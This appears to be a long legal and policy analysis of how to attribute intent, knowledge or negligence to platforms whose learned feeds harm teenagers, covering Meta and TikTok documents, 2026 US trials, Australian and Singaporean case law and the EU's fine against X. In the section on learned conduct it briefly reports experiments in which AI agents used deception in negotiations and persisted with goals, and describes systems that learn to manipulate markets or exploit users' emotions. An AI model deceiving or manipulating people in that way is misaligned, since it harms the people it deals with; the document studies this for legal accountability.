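A dispute over Instagram's cosmetic-surgery filters left a fuller record, according to a 2023 complaint by Massachusetts. Staff proposed banning filters that imitate surgery, after outside experts had warned that they could harm girls' body image. In 2020 Zuckerberg rejected the ban, arguing that users wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. A senior colleague objected in writing. If the complaint is accurate, it shows what remedy staff proposed, who rejected it and why. The company's best defence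 is that the evidence of harm was still weak, so the auditor would have to compare what the experts told Meta with what reached Zuckerberg.

TikTok's documents come closest to the teenager's case. In October 2024 a faulty redaction exposed parts of a complaint by Kentucky's attorney general. The exposed passages described a TikTok employee who followed accounts that posted sad material, fell into a "negative" filter bubble within 20 minutes, and reported feeling sadder because of it. The company had also calculated that people were likely to form a habit after 260 videos, which can take less than 35 minutes to watch.

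TikTok had a remedy, a prompt that appeared after an hour of use. In a test, it reduced teenagers' average daily use by 1.4 per cent, from about 108.5 minutes to 107. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and the company judged the tool partly by press coverage. TikTok replied that the complaint had cherry-picked misleading quotes and taken outdated documents out of context. It also pointed to its default screen-time limits, parental controls, removal of suspected underage users and private accounts for those under 16.

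These passages show that someone at TikTok had seen the pattern and that at least one remedy barely worked. To classify the pattern as "tolerated", an auditor would also need evidence of who read the employee's account of the sad videos and whether those readers considered changing the ranking.

### The American trials

In March 2026 juries decided two of these cases within a day of each other. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley G.M. said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as the remaining defendants.

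American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The defence often objected when questions turned to content. The case was therefore a poor test of whether a company is liable when its ranking selects harmful videos, which is the main issue for the teenager.

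The jury answered yes to every question about negligence and failure to warn, by ten votes to two, as Good Morning America (2026) reported. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 per cent of it from Meta. According to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, it added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google. California does not allow punitive damages for negligence alone. It requires malice, oppression or fraud, but malice can include conscious disregard for other people's safety. The verdict therefore fits "tolerated" at least as well as "designed".

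New Mexico sued Meta over its design choices and its statements about safety. A jury found that Meta had breached the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in penalties. It determined that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, according to NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*. In August the judge, sitting without a jury, found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis, as Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* reports. The state had asked for $3.7 billion to address the crisis (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*), and the judge awarded $567 million.

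*Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026) reports that the judge also found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations. This is not a finding that Meta set out to make children ill. The order limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, but PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that it sets no deadline and covers only New Mexico.

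A federal trial in Oakland could have tested the documents more thoroughly, but it opened on 18 August and the parties settled on 26 August. *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the states showed jurors internal material describing young users as "the best ones" and teenagers as "hooked". Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta consistently put profit before safety. Meta called its safety practices best-in-class, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend them before the settlement. Zuckerberg had not yet appeared, though *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) lists him among the expected witnesses.

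Meta settled the case without a jury deciding what it had known. The judge has approved the deal, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports. Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years, depending on whether its rivals accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). It must also set daily time limits for minors, ban cosmetic-surgery filters for them and offer them a feed without personalisation, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

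| Case | Claims | Result | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley G.M. against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Negligence and failure to warn | Verdict of 25 March 2026, $6 million in total | The judge upheld it in June; both companies appealed in July |
| New Mexico against Meta | Unfair practices and public nuisance | Verdict of 24 March and ruling of 6 August, $942 million in total | Meta said it would appeal both |
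| States against Meta, Oakland | Harmful design, misleading safety claims and misuse of young children's data | Settled on 26 August | Court approval |
| Kentucky school district against four companies | Disruption and costs for schools | Settled before trial | More than 1,200 similar suits |
| Second Los Angeles plaintiff, R.K.C. | Similar to Kaley's | Dropped his claims against Meta in July without payment; Google, TikTok and Snap had settled | None against Meta |
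| Next Los Angeles trial | Harm to children's mental health | Meta and Snap settled during jury selection in October and November | More trials due in 2027 |
| Alabama against TikTok | Addictive design and misleading safety claims | Trial scheduled for 28 September | At least 27 other states have sued |

Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* cautions against reading much into the early results in Los Angeles. A company may settle a weak case to avoid publicity, and a plaintiff may drop a strong case after the other defendants have paid.

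Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and says it is confident in its record of protecting young people. It presented the Oakland settlement as a new standard for the industry and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar measures. Google argues that the Los Angeles case misunderstood YouTube, which it describes in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) as a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site. Meta's point about complexity matters most when deciding what caused harm in a single person's case, and explains less about why staff who had found a risk could not get a remedy approved.

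### Ways to misread a document

People choose which internal documents to leak and which parts to quote. The headline from one of Haugen's disclosures was that one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are ‘bad’, but…* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) points out that on the same graph 37 per cent said it made them feel better. Meta was right to complain about the headline, but an average benefit would not excuse ignoring the fifth who felt worse, especially if staff could identify them. The auditor should ask for the whole presentation, the underlying data and any studies on the same question that found nothing.

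A single employee's opinion is also easy to mistake for company policy. In one chat from the American litigation, a Meta researcher called Instagram a drug and a colleague joked that they were "basically pushers". This may only be two people complaining about work. An auditor should check what the writers' jobs were, what evidence they had, and whether anyone senior saw the message and responded. The same caution applies to the employee's explanation of why Facebook dropped the 2019 proposal, since that employee may not have taken part in the decision.

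Some of the most useful documents may be missing because of legal privilege, which keeps requests for legal advice and the advice confidential. Companies can try to extend privilege to ordinary discussions by copying in a lawyer. In 2025 the judge in the Prime case criticised Amazon for withholding many documents as privileged, most of which it later handed over. That October a judge in Washington, DC, refused to let Meta use privilege to withhold some communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers about limiting their findings on teenagers. Meta said these discussions were routine and nobody had deleted any research. A court can appoint someone independent to read disputed documents and decide which are privileged.

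Deleted messages are harder to deal with. In a 2023 competition case, a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve staff chats that its system erased after 24 hours, even though it knew it had to keep evidence. In such cases, a court can allow jurors to infer that the missing messages would have hurt the company. An auditor should be more cautious about drawing that inference if the chats disappeared under an ordinary policy before anyone expected a dispute, because staff also delete things for routine reasons. Calendar entries, version histories and replies in other people's mailboxes can fill some of the gaps.

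### When it pays not to look

If companies suffer for what their own researchers find, they may stop doing the research. Meta, for example, would have had much less trouble if it had never run Project Mercury. In September 2025, current and former employees told the US Senate that Meta's lawyers had restricted research into children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, since 2022.

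A simple calculation shows when ignorance is profitable. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a feed harms teenagers. A test costs €1 million and a repair €30 million. If the harm exists and continues, a regulator has a 50 per cent chance of catching it, and fines the company €100 million if it knew and €20 million if it never looked. The expected costs, in millions of euros, are:

do not test: 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3

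test and repair: 1 + 0.3 × 30 = 10

test and ignore the result: 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 16

The company's cheapest choice is not to test. Doubling the fine for ignoring a known harm would not change this, because it would only raise the cost of testing and then ignoring the harm. But if the fine for failing to look rose from €20 million to €80 million, not testing would cost €12 million, and testing and repairing would become the best choice. The worry about punishing companies for what they know is therefore a reason to treat wilful ignorance almost as seriously as knowledge. The DSA's duty to assess risks is a start, provided that regulators check the quality of the tests as well as the paperwork.

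The calculation also assumes that a company pays nothing more once it repairs the harm, but its study may become the main exhibit in a lawsuit over harm done before the repair. One remedy is to reduce the fine for a company that finds a problem itself, reports it promptly and fixes it by an agreed date. Aviation has a similar scheme, in which pilots who report certain safety mistakes can avoid a penalty. The reduction should depend on the repair, or a company could qualify by sending in reports and changing nothing.

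Regulators could also make companies register important safety studies before the results are in, so that a project that ends early leaves a record. Or they could give some of the research to outsiders whom the company cannot stop. The Oakland settlement does a little of this, since its independent auditor will have broad access to information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. Outside testing protects the public even if the company no longer wants the results, but outsiders may miss risks that the company's engineers would have spotted, so the company still needs a reason to let its own staff investigate.

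## Attributing intent or negligence when the system learned the conduct

Internal documents sometimes reveal what a company wanted, but when the system learned the pattern, they may show only hundreds of people doing ordinary jobs, none of whom chose to send the teenager sad videos. A court then has to decide whether the company itself intended the harm, knew of it or was careless. Judges and scholars have proposed at least four ways to do this, and they disagree most about the period before anyone at the company noticed the pattern.

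### The ladder of mental states

The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, sets out four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence (Gervais and Nay, 2026, *The Phantom Agent*). Courts also recognise wilful blindness, meaning deliberately avoiding knowledge, and generally treat it as equivalent to knowledge.

| Mental state | Meaning | In the teenager's case | Finding |
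|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The company acts in order to produce the result | Staff reward viewing time because low moods lengthen sessions | Designed |
| Knowledge | It is aware of the result, or practically certain of it | Staff see a test in which the feed deepens low moods, and change nothing | Tolerated, if they could have reduced the effect |
| Wilful blindness | It thinks the result highly probable and avoids finding out | A manager cancels the test because she expects bad news | Treated as tolerated, although nobody saw proof |
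| Recklessness | It is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead | Staff know that a new model may exploit low moods and launch it without safeguards | Emergent at first, with serious fault |
| Negligence | It overlooks a risk that a reasonable company would have noticed | Nobody checks how the feed treats unhappy teenagers | Emergent, with fault |
| No fault | Reasonable checks would not have revealed the risk | Staff test carefully and find nothing | Emergent, without fault |

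"Emergent" covers everything from recklessness to bad luck, so an auditor who uses the word should say which of these the evidence supports. Recklessness and negligence are the easiest to confuse, but recklessness requires that the company knew of the risk, while negligence requires only that it should have known.

### Why a learned pattern is hard to place on the ladder

The steps describe what somebody had in mind when they acted. If a model learns to manipulate people by itself, there may be no such person. Gervais and Nay give the example of a trading system that learns to manipulate a market, though no programmer, user or operator intended it to. Scholars call the result a "responsibility gap".

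Knowledge can also be spread across so many employees that none of them knows enough to see the problem. Suppose an analyst at the platform knows that fifteen-year-olds are watching more late at night, a researcher knows that unhappy teenagers linger on sad videos, and a support worker has read forty complaints from parents. Together they have good reason to suspect the feed, but they have never shared what they know. American courts have sometimes added up what different employees knew and attributed the total to the company. This is reasonable if the company could easily have combined what the three knew. Otherwise, the total is better evidence that the company was negligent in how it shared information than that it knew about the harm. This method can't establish purpose, because combining several innocent aims doesn't produce a guilty one.

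Gervais and Nay propose examining the decision to release the system, which somebody made on a known date and which may have been reckless even if no one foresaw the exact harm. They support this with two of their own experiments, in which AI agents kept pursuing their goals after repeated setbacks and sometimes used deception in negotiations. As such evidence accumulates, companies will find it harder to claim they were unaware of the risk.

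The decision to launch is a useful place to look for fault, but a general awareness that models can behave unexpectedly can't be enough to make it reckless. Every developer has that awareness, so every launch would be reckless. Gervais and Nay limit the argument to high-risk uses, which include interactions with minors, and to launches without adequate safeguards. Their experiments also used agents that plan and negotiate, so the results are weak evidence of what a video feed is likely to learn. For a feed, an auditor would need evidence that the people who approved the launch knew about this kind of risk in this kind of system. Gervais and Nay also want criminal law to remain a last resort, because stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far could damage its credibility.

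### Looking to the programmers' state of mind

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a computer program's owner "knew". B2C2, a trading firm, used software that offered to sell ether at about 10 bitcoin each, far above the normal price, whenever it found too few other orders on the market. On 19 April 2017 a fault at Quoine, which ran the cryptocurrency exchange, forced two customers' accounts to buy at whatever price was available, and they bought from B2C2. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake.

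No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority of the judges reasoned that a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer told it to do. They therefore assessed B2C2's knowledge by what its programmer, Mr Boonen, knew between writing the software and the trade. They included the time after he wrote it because someone who later discovers a problem and lets the program run to profit from it is also at fault.

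On the evidence, Boonen had chosen the extreme price mainly to protect his firm if something unexpected happened. To have had the required knowledge, he would have needed to foresee an extraordinary chain of failures at another company. The trades therefore stood. (The majority had already found that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange worked rather than about the terms of the trade, which was nearly enough to decide the case.)

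This approach works well when staff wrote the rule by hand. If a rule boosts sad videos for users in a low mood, it makes sense to ask its author why. The central premise fails when the system learned the behaviour. A trained model can be deterministic in the Court's sense, since the same viewing history may always produce the same ranking, but nobody programmed it to rank sad videos higher for this girl. The engineers who wrote the training code may truthfully say that they never thought about sadness. If the model keeps learning after release, the pattern may not have existed when they last changed the code.

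The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The English law firm Kingsley Napley commented that the case might have been much harder if the software had set its own price limits.

The majority's time limit is more useful than its focus on programmers because it allows an auditor to consider what the people running a system learned after they wrote it. In the teenager's case, what the engineers thought in January reveals almost nothing, but what the company knew after the researcher's report in June matters a great deal. *Quoine* is a contract case, so a regulator could use it only by analogy.

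Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would instead have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought if told what had happened. B2C2 would have failed that test, since Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. For the feed, the question would be whether a reasonable employee, shown a week of the teenager's videos, would have realised at once that something was wrong.

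That test works for learned behaviour because it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking when they programmed the system. But it attributes to the company a realisation that nobody there had. In *Quoine* this would only have reversed a windfall. It is a weaker basis for a fine, unless the auditor can also show that somebody should have been looking at such feeds.

### Reading intent from the system a company keeps running

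Australian judges have found another way to establish a company's intention without identifying a guilty employee. The leading case, *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), concerned Captain Cook College, which sold online courses. The government paid the fees, and students who stayed enrolled past a deadline owed the government that money. The College recruited through agents on commission, some of whom signed up people who did not understand the debt or could not do the course.

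Two safeguards had limited the damage. Staff called applicants about 48 hours after they applied, when the agent was no longer with them, and withdrew students who had not logged on and could not be reached. Enrolments were falling and agents were complaining, so on 7 September 2015 the College dropped both safeguards. It let agents start the calls while they were with the applicant, and it stopped withdrawing inactive students it could not reach.

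| | Ten months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Share of those past the first deadline who never logged on | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Fees claimed and kept (Australian dollars) | 7.4 million | 54.2 million |

The High Court of Australia rejected the College's argument that it had not intended any of this to happen to students, and dismissed its appeal. Justice Gordon reasoned that companies think and act through systems, and that "systems are inherently purposive", so a court can infer what a company intended from how its system works. She listed several kinds of useful evidence, including pay criteria, complaint procedures and the default settings of automated programs. Justice Edelman added that a court can attribute the actions of automated processes directly to a company if senior people authorised the system that produced them.

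Both judges drew on a theory by Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, called "systems intentionality". Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A company has no natural mind, so it pursues its purposes through systems, policies and practices.
2. Systems exist to achieve something, so a company that adopts one is acting deliberately.
3. A system rarely works by luck, so a court may presume that the company knows the features it needs in order to work. The company can try to prove an accident or a mistake.
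4. Whether the company also intended a particular result is a separate question. The answer depends on the whole system, including its default settings, the steps it leaves out and the way the company responds to harm.
5. If the same harm keeps recurring and the company does not correct it, a claim of error becomes hard to believe.

Bant compares this to a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. The first time may be a mistake, but if the cook keeps using the same recipe, one can conclude that the cook wants pancakes.

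An auditor could analyze the teenager's feed this way without finding anyone at the company who had thought about sad videos. The relevant features would be the reward for viewing time, autoplay switched on by default for minors, the lack of a limit on repeated sad videos, and the company's habit of launching whichever version keeps people watching longest. The company's response to complaints would matter as much as any of these. This approach would also help with the question of how to establish a company's own fault, which *Deutsche Wohnen* left open.

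However, the College's case was much easier than a typical case about a feed. Its people had removed the safeguards by hand, after a colleague warned them in writing. They also knew that at a partner organisation without such safeguards, about 85 per cent of the students who passed the deadline had never logged on. Most importantly, the College's new income depended on students who should not have enrolled. A feed can work well for nearly everyone without making any teenager sadder, so its commercial success does not imply that the company knew about the harm. Bant's third step therefore supports a finding that the company knew its feed rewarded viewing time, but not that it knew how the model was getting that viewing time from unhappy users.

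The inference is stronger once the company has had a chance to change the feed, as when the director in the earlier example rejected a limit on sad videos. Edelman's definition of intention covers whatever someone chooses as a means to an end, even reluctantly. In his example, a fugitive who flies from London to Manchester to escape pursuit intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be. The director may similarly regret the sad videos, but she kept them to meet her target. An Australian court might call that intended, while an auditor using the three labels would call it tolerated, because the company never set out to produce the influence. The auditor should describe what the director knew and decided before applying any label, since the legal meaning of "intended" varies.

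What counts as intent also varies between countries. Edelman treats knowledge that a result is inevitable only as evidence of intending it. American tort law, which covers claims for compensation, treats people who know that a result is substantially certain as if they had wanted it.

Courts have not yet settled how far the Australian approach extends. The consumer law in *Productivity Partners* expressly applies to a "system of conduct", and many other laws do not. Bant argues that two more of the seven judges endorsed Gordon's reasoning, but accepts that much depends on later courts. She also disagrees with Edelman about who must have approved the system. If only systems authorised by senior people count, executives could protect the company by staying ignorant of what their staff do. Bant proposes that long-standing practice should be enough, though a company might then have to answer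 for habits that its leaders would have stopped. Her test is easier to apply to how platforms work, because the way junior teams routinely launch changes can shape a feed as much as any decision by the board.

A federal judge also cited the theory in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Holista Colltech Ltd* (2024), a case about a company's duty to disclose information to investors, according to the University of Western Australia's entry on the case.

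Individuals can also be liable. Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the College's parent company, was liable because he knew the essential facts and took part, whether or not he thought the conduct was wrong. The Federal Court dealt with penalties in May 2025. The law firm Sprintlaw concludes that senior managers who approve or maintain a risky system may face personal penalties and a ban from running companies.

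### Treating the algorithm as part of the company's mind

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would attribute the algorithm's decisions to the company. He starts from the "extended mind thesis" in philosophy, which holds that a person's mind can include things outside the head. Someone may use a notebook of addresses, for example, much as other people use their memory. Companies rely on servers and algorithms in a similar way. In an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, Diamantis argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" the information on their servers and "intend" the decisions of their automated systems. Otherwise they could escape liability by giving employees' work to algorithms.

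This would close the responsibility gap almost completely. If the model inferred the teenager's low mood and used it to choose videos, the law would treat the company as having known about her mood and intended to use it. Technical tests of machine intent would then matter legally, because the system's aims would count as the company's.

It is difficult to decide how much of the data on a platform's servers counts as the company's knowledge. The servers record every pause and swipe by every user. If the company knows everything that could be worked out from those records, it knows of every harm that a clever enough analyst could find, and a finding of "emergent" becomes nearly impossible. One sensible limit would be to count only information that the system actually uses. The company would then know about a user's low mood if it affected the ranking, but not if it was merely detectable in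 old logs.

Even so, the theory makes it harder to tell a company that set out to exploit users' sadness from one whose model learned to do so overnight. Systems intentionality preserves more of this distinction because it depends on what the company chose and kept. Bant stresses that the automated system is not an autonomous agent with intentions that could be attributed to the company.

Some scholars would go further and make AI systems legal persons that could themselves be liable. Shruti Rajagopalan argues that this is neither necessary nor sufficient, in a paper presented in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. A feed is an especially poor candidate for personhood because its owner can already pay a fine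 and change the ranking.

### Asking only whether the company took enough care

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should largely stop looking for intent. AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, they point out, so a law that requires intention might give immunity to anyone who uses such a program. The law can already deal with people and organisations whose intentions are unknown or nonexistent by presuming that they intended the foreseeable consequences of their actions, or by comparing their conduct with that of a reasonable person.

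Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that the law's best reason for asking what a defendant actually thought is to protect human freedom. For example, American law makes it hard for public figures to win defamation cases because people who fear being sued for an honest mistake may stay silent. An AI program has no freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so this reason doesn't apply to it. They conclude that the people and companies who design, train and use such programs should have to take reasonable care, whatever they intended, and should not be able to lower that standard by replacing a human with a machine.

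This fits the teenager's case. If a human editor had spent the week choosing sad videos for an unhappy fifteen-year-old, nobody would accept that replacing the editor with a model reduced the care the company owed her. An auditor can also investigate carelessness using tests, costs and published research, without reconstructing anyone's thoughts.

The weak point of this argument is that the program's makers will pay the damages, and fear of liability can make them too cautious. A platform worried about being sued over sad videos might hide all of them, including those in which other teenagers describe how they got help. Ayres and Balkin reply to a version of this objection about listeners. They note that the standard of protection in defamation law is generally the same whether one starts from the rights of speakers or of listeners, so listeners' interests do not justify a special test for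 AI. Platforms could still be too cautious in practice, and the better protection against that is a standard of care that counts the value of what a safeguard would hide.

A standard of care can lead to the same finding against a company that exploited users' low moods on purpose and one that forgot to check for them. A regulator still needs evidence of knowledge or purpose to choose the right fine and order.

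### Calculating whether a safeguard was worth its cost

Reasonable care sounds vague, but one can sometimes make it fairly exact. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P the probability of the harm, and L the size of the loss.

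Suppose a platform has one million users under 18. A limit on repeated sad videos would cost €4 million a year. Without it, each of these users has a 0.2 per cent chance of suffering a harm worth €5,000, such as the cost of treatment and lost schooling. The limit would prevent that harm.

expected harm = 1,000,000 × 0.002 × €5,000 = €10 million

Without the limit, about 2,000 teenagers a year would be harmed. The limit costs €4 million and prevents €10 million of harm, so leaving it out is negligent. That would change only if the risk were below 0.08 per cent, because the expected harm would then be less than the cost.

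The company will probably dispute the figures, and small changes can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Harm prevented | Cost | Negligent to omit the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | €10 million | €4 million | Yes |
| The limit prevents only 30 per cent of the harm | €3 million | €4 million | No |
| The limit also hides helpful videos worth €7 a year to each young user | €10 million | €11 million | No, unless a more precise limit exists |
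| The best evidence at the time put the risk at 0.05 per cent | €2.5 million | €4 million | No, until better evidence appeared |

The last row matters most for an audit. The formula should use the estimates a reasonable company would have made at the time of the decision, not later research findings. An auditor therefore needs to date both the evidence about risk and the decision.

It is fairer to count what users lose when the limit hides something they value than to count lost advertising revenue, which the company may also want to add to the cost. Some of that revenue comes from teenagers who keep watching because they feel too low to stop, so counting it would let the company justify a harm by how much it earns from it. If the limit reduced revenue by €8 million, adding that loss would bring the total cost to €12 million and make omitting the limit seem reasonable.

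So far the example assumes that the company knew the risk, but the same reasoning applies to whether it should have tested for one. Suppose there was only a 10 per cent chance that the feed had this effect, and a test costing €200,000 would have shown whether it did. If the test found the effect, adding the limit would bring a net benefit of €10 million − €4 million = €6 million in the first year.

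expected benefit of testing = 0.1 × €6 million = €600,000

That is three times the cost of the test, so it was negligent not to run it.

The formula puts a price on a teenager's distress, and it would permit the company to let 2,000 children suffer if protecting them cost €11 million. Many people would reject that on moral grounds. The DSA does not prescribe the formula, but its requirement of reasonable and proportionate measures calls for some comparison of costs and benefits. Writing the figures down at least forces the company and the auditor to say which figures they dispute.

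### What a company can foresee when the whole industry has seen it

A harm can be foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would occur. The Singapore Court of Appeal accepted that programmers cannot predict the future and asked only whether they knew, or should have known, of the type of mistake that occurred. Similarly, a platform doesn't have to predict that its model will recommend videos about loneliness to a particular girl on a particular day for the harm to be foreseeable.

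The argument over whether a platform could have foreseen a harm will usually be about how broadly to describe the type of harm. The most useful description is specific enough that a competent team could have designed a test for it, for example that a feed rewarded for viewing time may show more and more distressing videos to young users who linger on them. "Social media can harm teenagers" is too broad, because every platform could foresee it but it gives engineers nothing specific to test. Almost nobody could foresee something as narrow as "Videos about loneliness will fill the feeds of fifteen-year-olds who have just changed schools."

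Evidence from elsewhere in the industry can make such a harm foreseeable. In *Productivity Partners*, Senate inquiries and press reports had made the risk public before the College dropped its safeguards. The TikTok employee's account of a "negative" filter bubble became public in October 2024. After that date, a competitor with a similar design would struggle to argue that such a pattern was unforeseeable. It could still try to show that its own feed worked differently, but it would need to test the feed.

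A published study shows that a company could have known about a risk, but recklessness requires proof that somebody there did know. Better documentation of risks is therefore not enough on its own to bring about the shift from negligence to recklessness that Gervais and Nay expect in the courts. An email with the study attached, a briefing for managers about it or a note of a discussion of it would provide the proof. If the auditor instead finds that staff decided not to read the research or run an available test because they feared the answer, the case becomes one of wilful blindness.

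In these circumstances, "the algorithm did it" is a weak defence. Employees selected the objective, approved the launch and decided what to test, even if none of them selected the videos. American courts are also becoming less willing to treat a recommendation as somebody else's act. In *Anderson v TikTok*, a 2024 case about a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" that the app had recommended, a federal appeals court held that the platform's recommendations were its own expressive activity. The ruling concerns whose conduct the recommendations were, so a claimant who relies on it still has to prove fault.

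Gervais and Nay argue that if a chatbot built to maximise session time exploits emotional weaknesses, the harm is the design goal successfully carried out, not an accident. This may be close enough for product liability, since a maker can be liable for a deliberate design whose harm was foreseeable. But it overstates what the company wanted, which was only longer sessions.

The law is less clear when the main wrongdoer is a user, such as a scammer whose posts the feed spreads. LSJ (2025), an Australian legal journal, reported on a Federal Court ruling about whether a claim could go ahead. It noted that what a platform must know to be liable for helping such a user is an open question with broad implications.

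A company whose own feed caused the harm has a much better defence if it can produce dated records of its tests. Suppose it had checked every six months for the harms documented at other platforms, its model then learned a harmful behaviour that no published study had described, and staff corrected the model within weeks of the first report. An auditor should call that effect emergent and not the company's fault, even if the teenager suffered for a month.

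## How regulators have judged real cases

The European Commission has been able to fine platforms under the DSA without deciding whether anyone there meant to cause harm. It came closest to finding intent in its first fine, against X. The cases against TikTok and Meta are more like the teenager's case because they concern feeds that learn, but they are undecided. The outcome of a criminal inquiry in France may depend on what someone at X wanted.

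### X and the blue checkmark

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million. It did not publish its reasons, but Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released a redacted text in January 2026. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) imposes €45 million for a misleading checkmark, €35 million for an advertising archive that outsiders could barely search, and €40 million for obstructing researchers. It holds Elon Musk responsible alongside three companies because he controls them.

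Starting in 2009, Twitter gave a blue checkmark to well-known accounts after confirming who ran them. In November 2022, within two weeks of Musk's purchase, the company began selling the checkmark for $7.99 a month. Buyers did not have to prove their identity, but the badge looked almost the same as before, and clicking it still displayed "This account is verified".

The Commission argues under Article 25 that this combination deceives people, and it could establish most of that from the interface. X said that staff reviewed every application. The Commission calculated from the number of reviewers that each application got no more than 53 to 79 seconds on average. Users had to click three times to reach a help page explaining what the badge now meant, and in a survey of American users, more than half still thought that the badge required proof of identity.

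X objected that the Commission had never tested how the average European user understood the badge. The Commission replied that it doesn't need such tests when the deception is obvious, because the "average consumer" in EU law is a standard that authorities and judges apply, not a statistic. That is reasonable for a badge that says "verified" on an account nobody has verified, but it would be much less convincing for the teenager's feed, where nobody can see the effect by looking at the screen.

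None of this required evidence of what X knew, but the European Commission included some anyway, in section 4.3.4 of the decision. In date order, the main items are:

| Date | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch in November 2022 | Staff from several teams, including the legal team, write a long warning about the paid badge and share it with decision-makers | X had been told that the badge could confuse users and help impersonators |
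| November 2022 | Fake accounts of public figures and companies appear, and X pauses sales after two days | X saw that the warning about impersonators was right |
| August 2023 | X's risk assessment papers note that some users "may mistakenly interpret" the badge as proof of identity | X knew of the confusion when the DSA began to apply to it |
| By July 2024 | X tells the Commission that it never researched or tested how users understood the badge | X had not checked a risk that it had itself described |

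The oldest item, the staff's warning, is the weakest evidence, because the Commission relied on a news report and an interview with one former employee and quotes nothing directly from the warning. X did not deny that the document existed, but answered that it concerned an early version and that X had since added safeguards against impersonation. Those safeguards did not make the changed meaning of the badge any less confusing. The papers from August 2023 are stronger evidence because X wrote them, in the month when the DSA began to apply to it.

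X complained that using a company's risk assessment against it will lead companies to write less in the next one. The Commission replied that ignoring the assessments would turn them into a formality. Both are probably right, and the solution is to penalise companies for vague assessments as well as for frank ones they don't act on.

In section 4.3.7, a single paragraph on X's financial incentives, the Commission argues that X profited from the deception by using the badge's old reputation to sell subscriptions. This is plausible, since a badge is worth more if people think it is hard to get. But the section contains no sales figures, internal forecasts or messages proposing to profit from the confusion. Musk had explained the change differently in public, attacking the old "lords & peasants system" and offering the badge to everyone for $8. X told the Commission that it wanted to reduce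 fake accounts, and that its safeguards were inconsistent with any intention to deceive.

There is therefore strong evidence that X tolerated the confusion from August 2023 onwards, especially as X could have removed much of it by changing one word on the label. The evidence that X designed the confusion, by keeping the old badge to mislead people, is circumstantial.

### A delay of exactly 200 seconds

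The archive of advertisements is a better example of how a design can reveal intent. Anyone who requested a report from it had to wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if the report turned out to be empty. The European Commission examined the tool and found that the user's browser asked every two seconds whether the report was ready, and that the tool released the report only after the hundredth request:

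100 requests × 2 seconds = 200 seconds

The Commission then sent the hundred requests faster and received accurate reports in about 15 seconds. This was a small ablation test, because changing one component removed nearly all of the delay.

The delay mattered because the tool accepted only one advertiser and one country at a time. A researcher who wanted reports on 200 advertisers in all 27 EU countries would need 5,400 of them. Fetching them one after another would take 300 hours with the delay and 22.5 hours without it.

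X denied slowing the tool on purpose and blamed its technical architecture, which it said would be expensive to change. Yet it had told the Commission that each report "should take 3.334 minutes", that internal testing had confirmed this, and that engineers monitored it. Users saw a notice saying that the wait could depend on their search.

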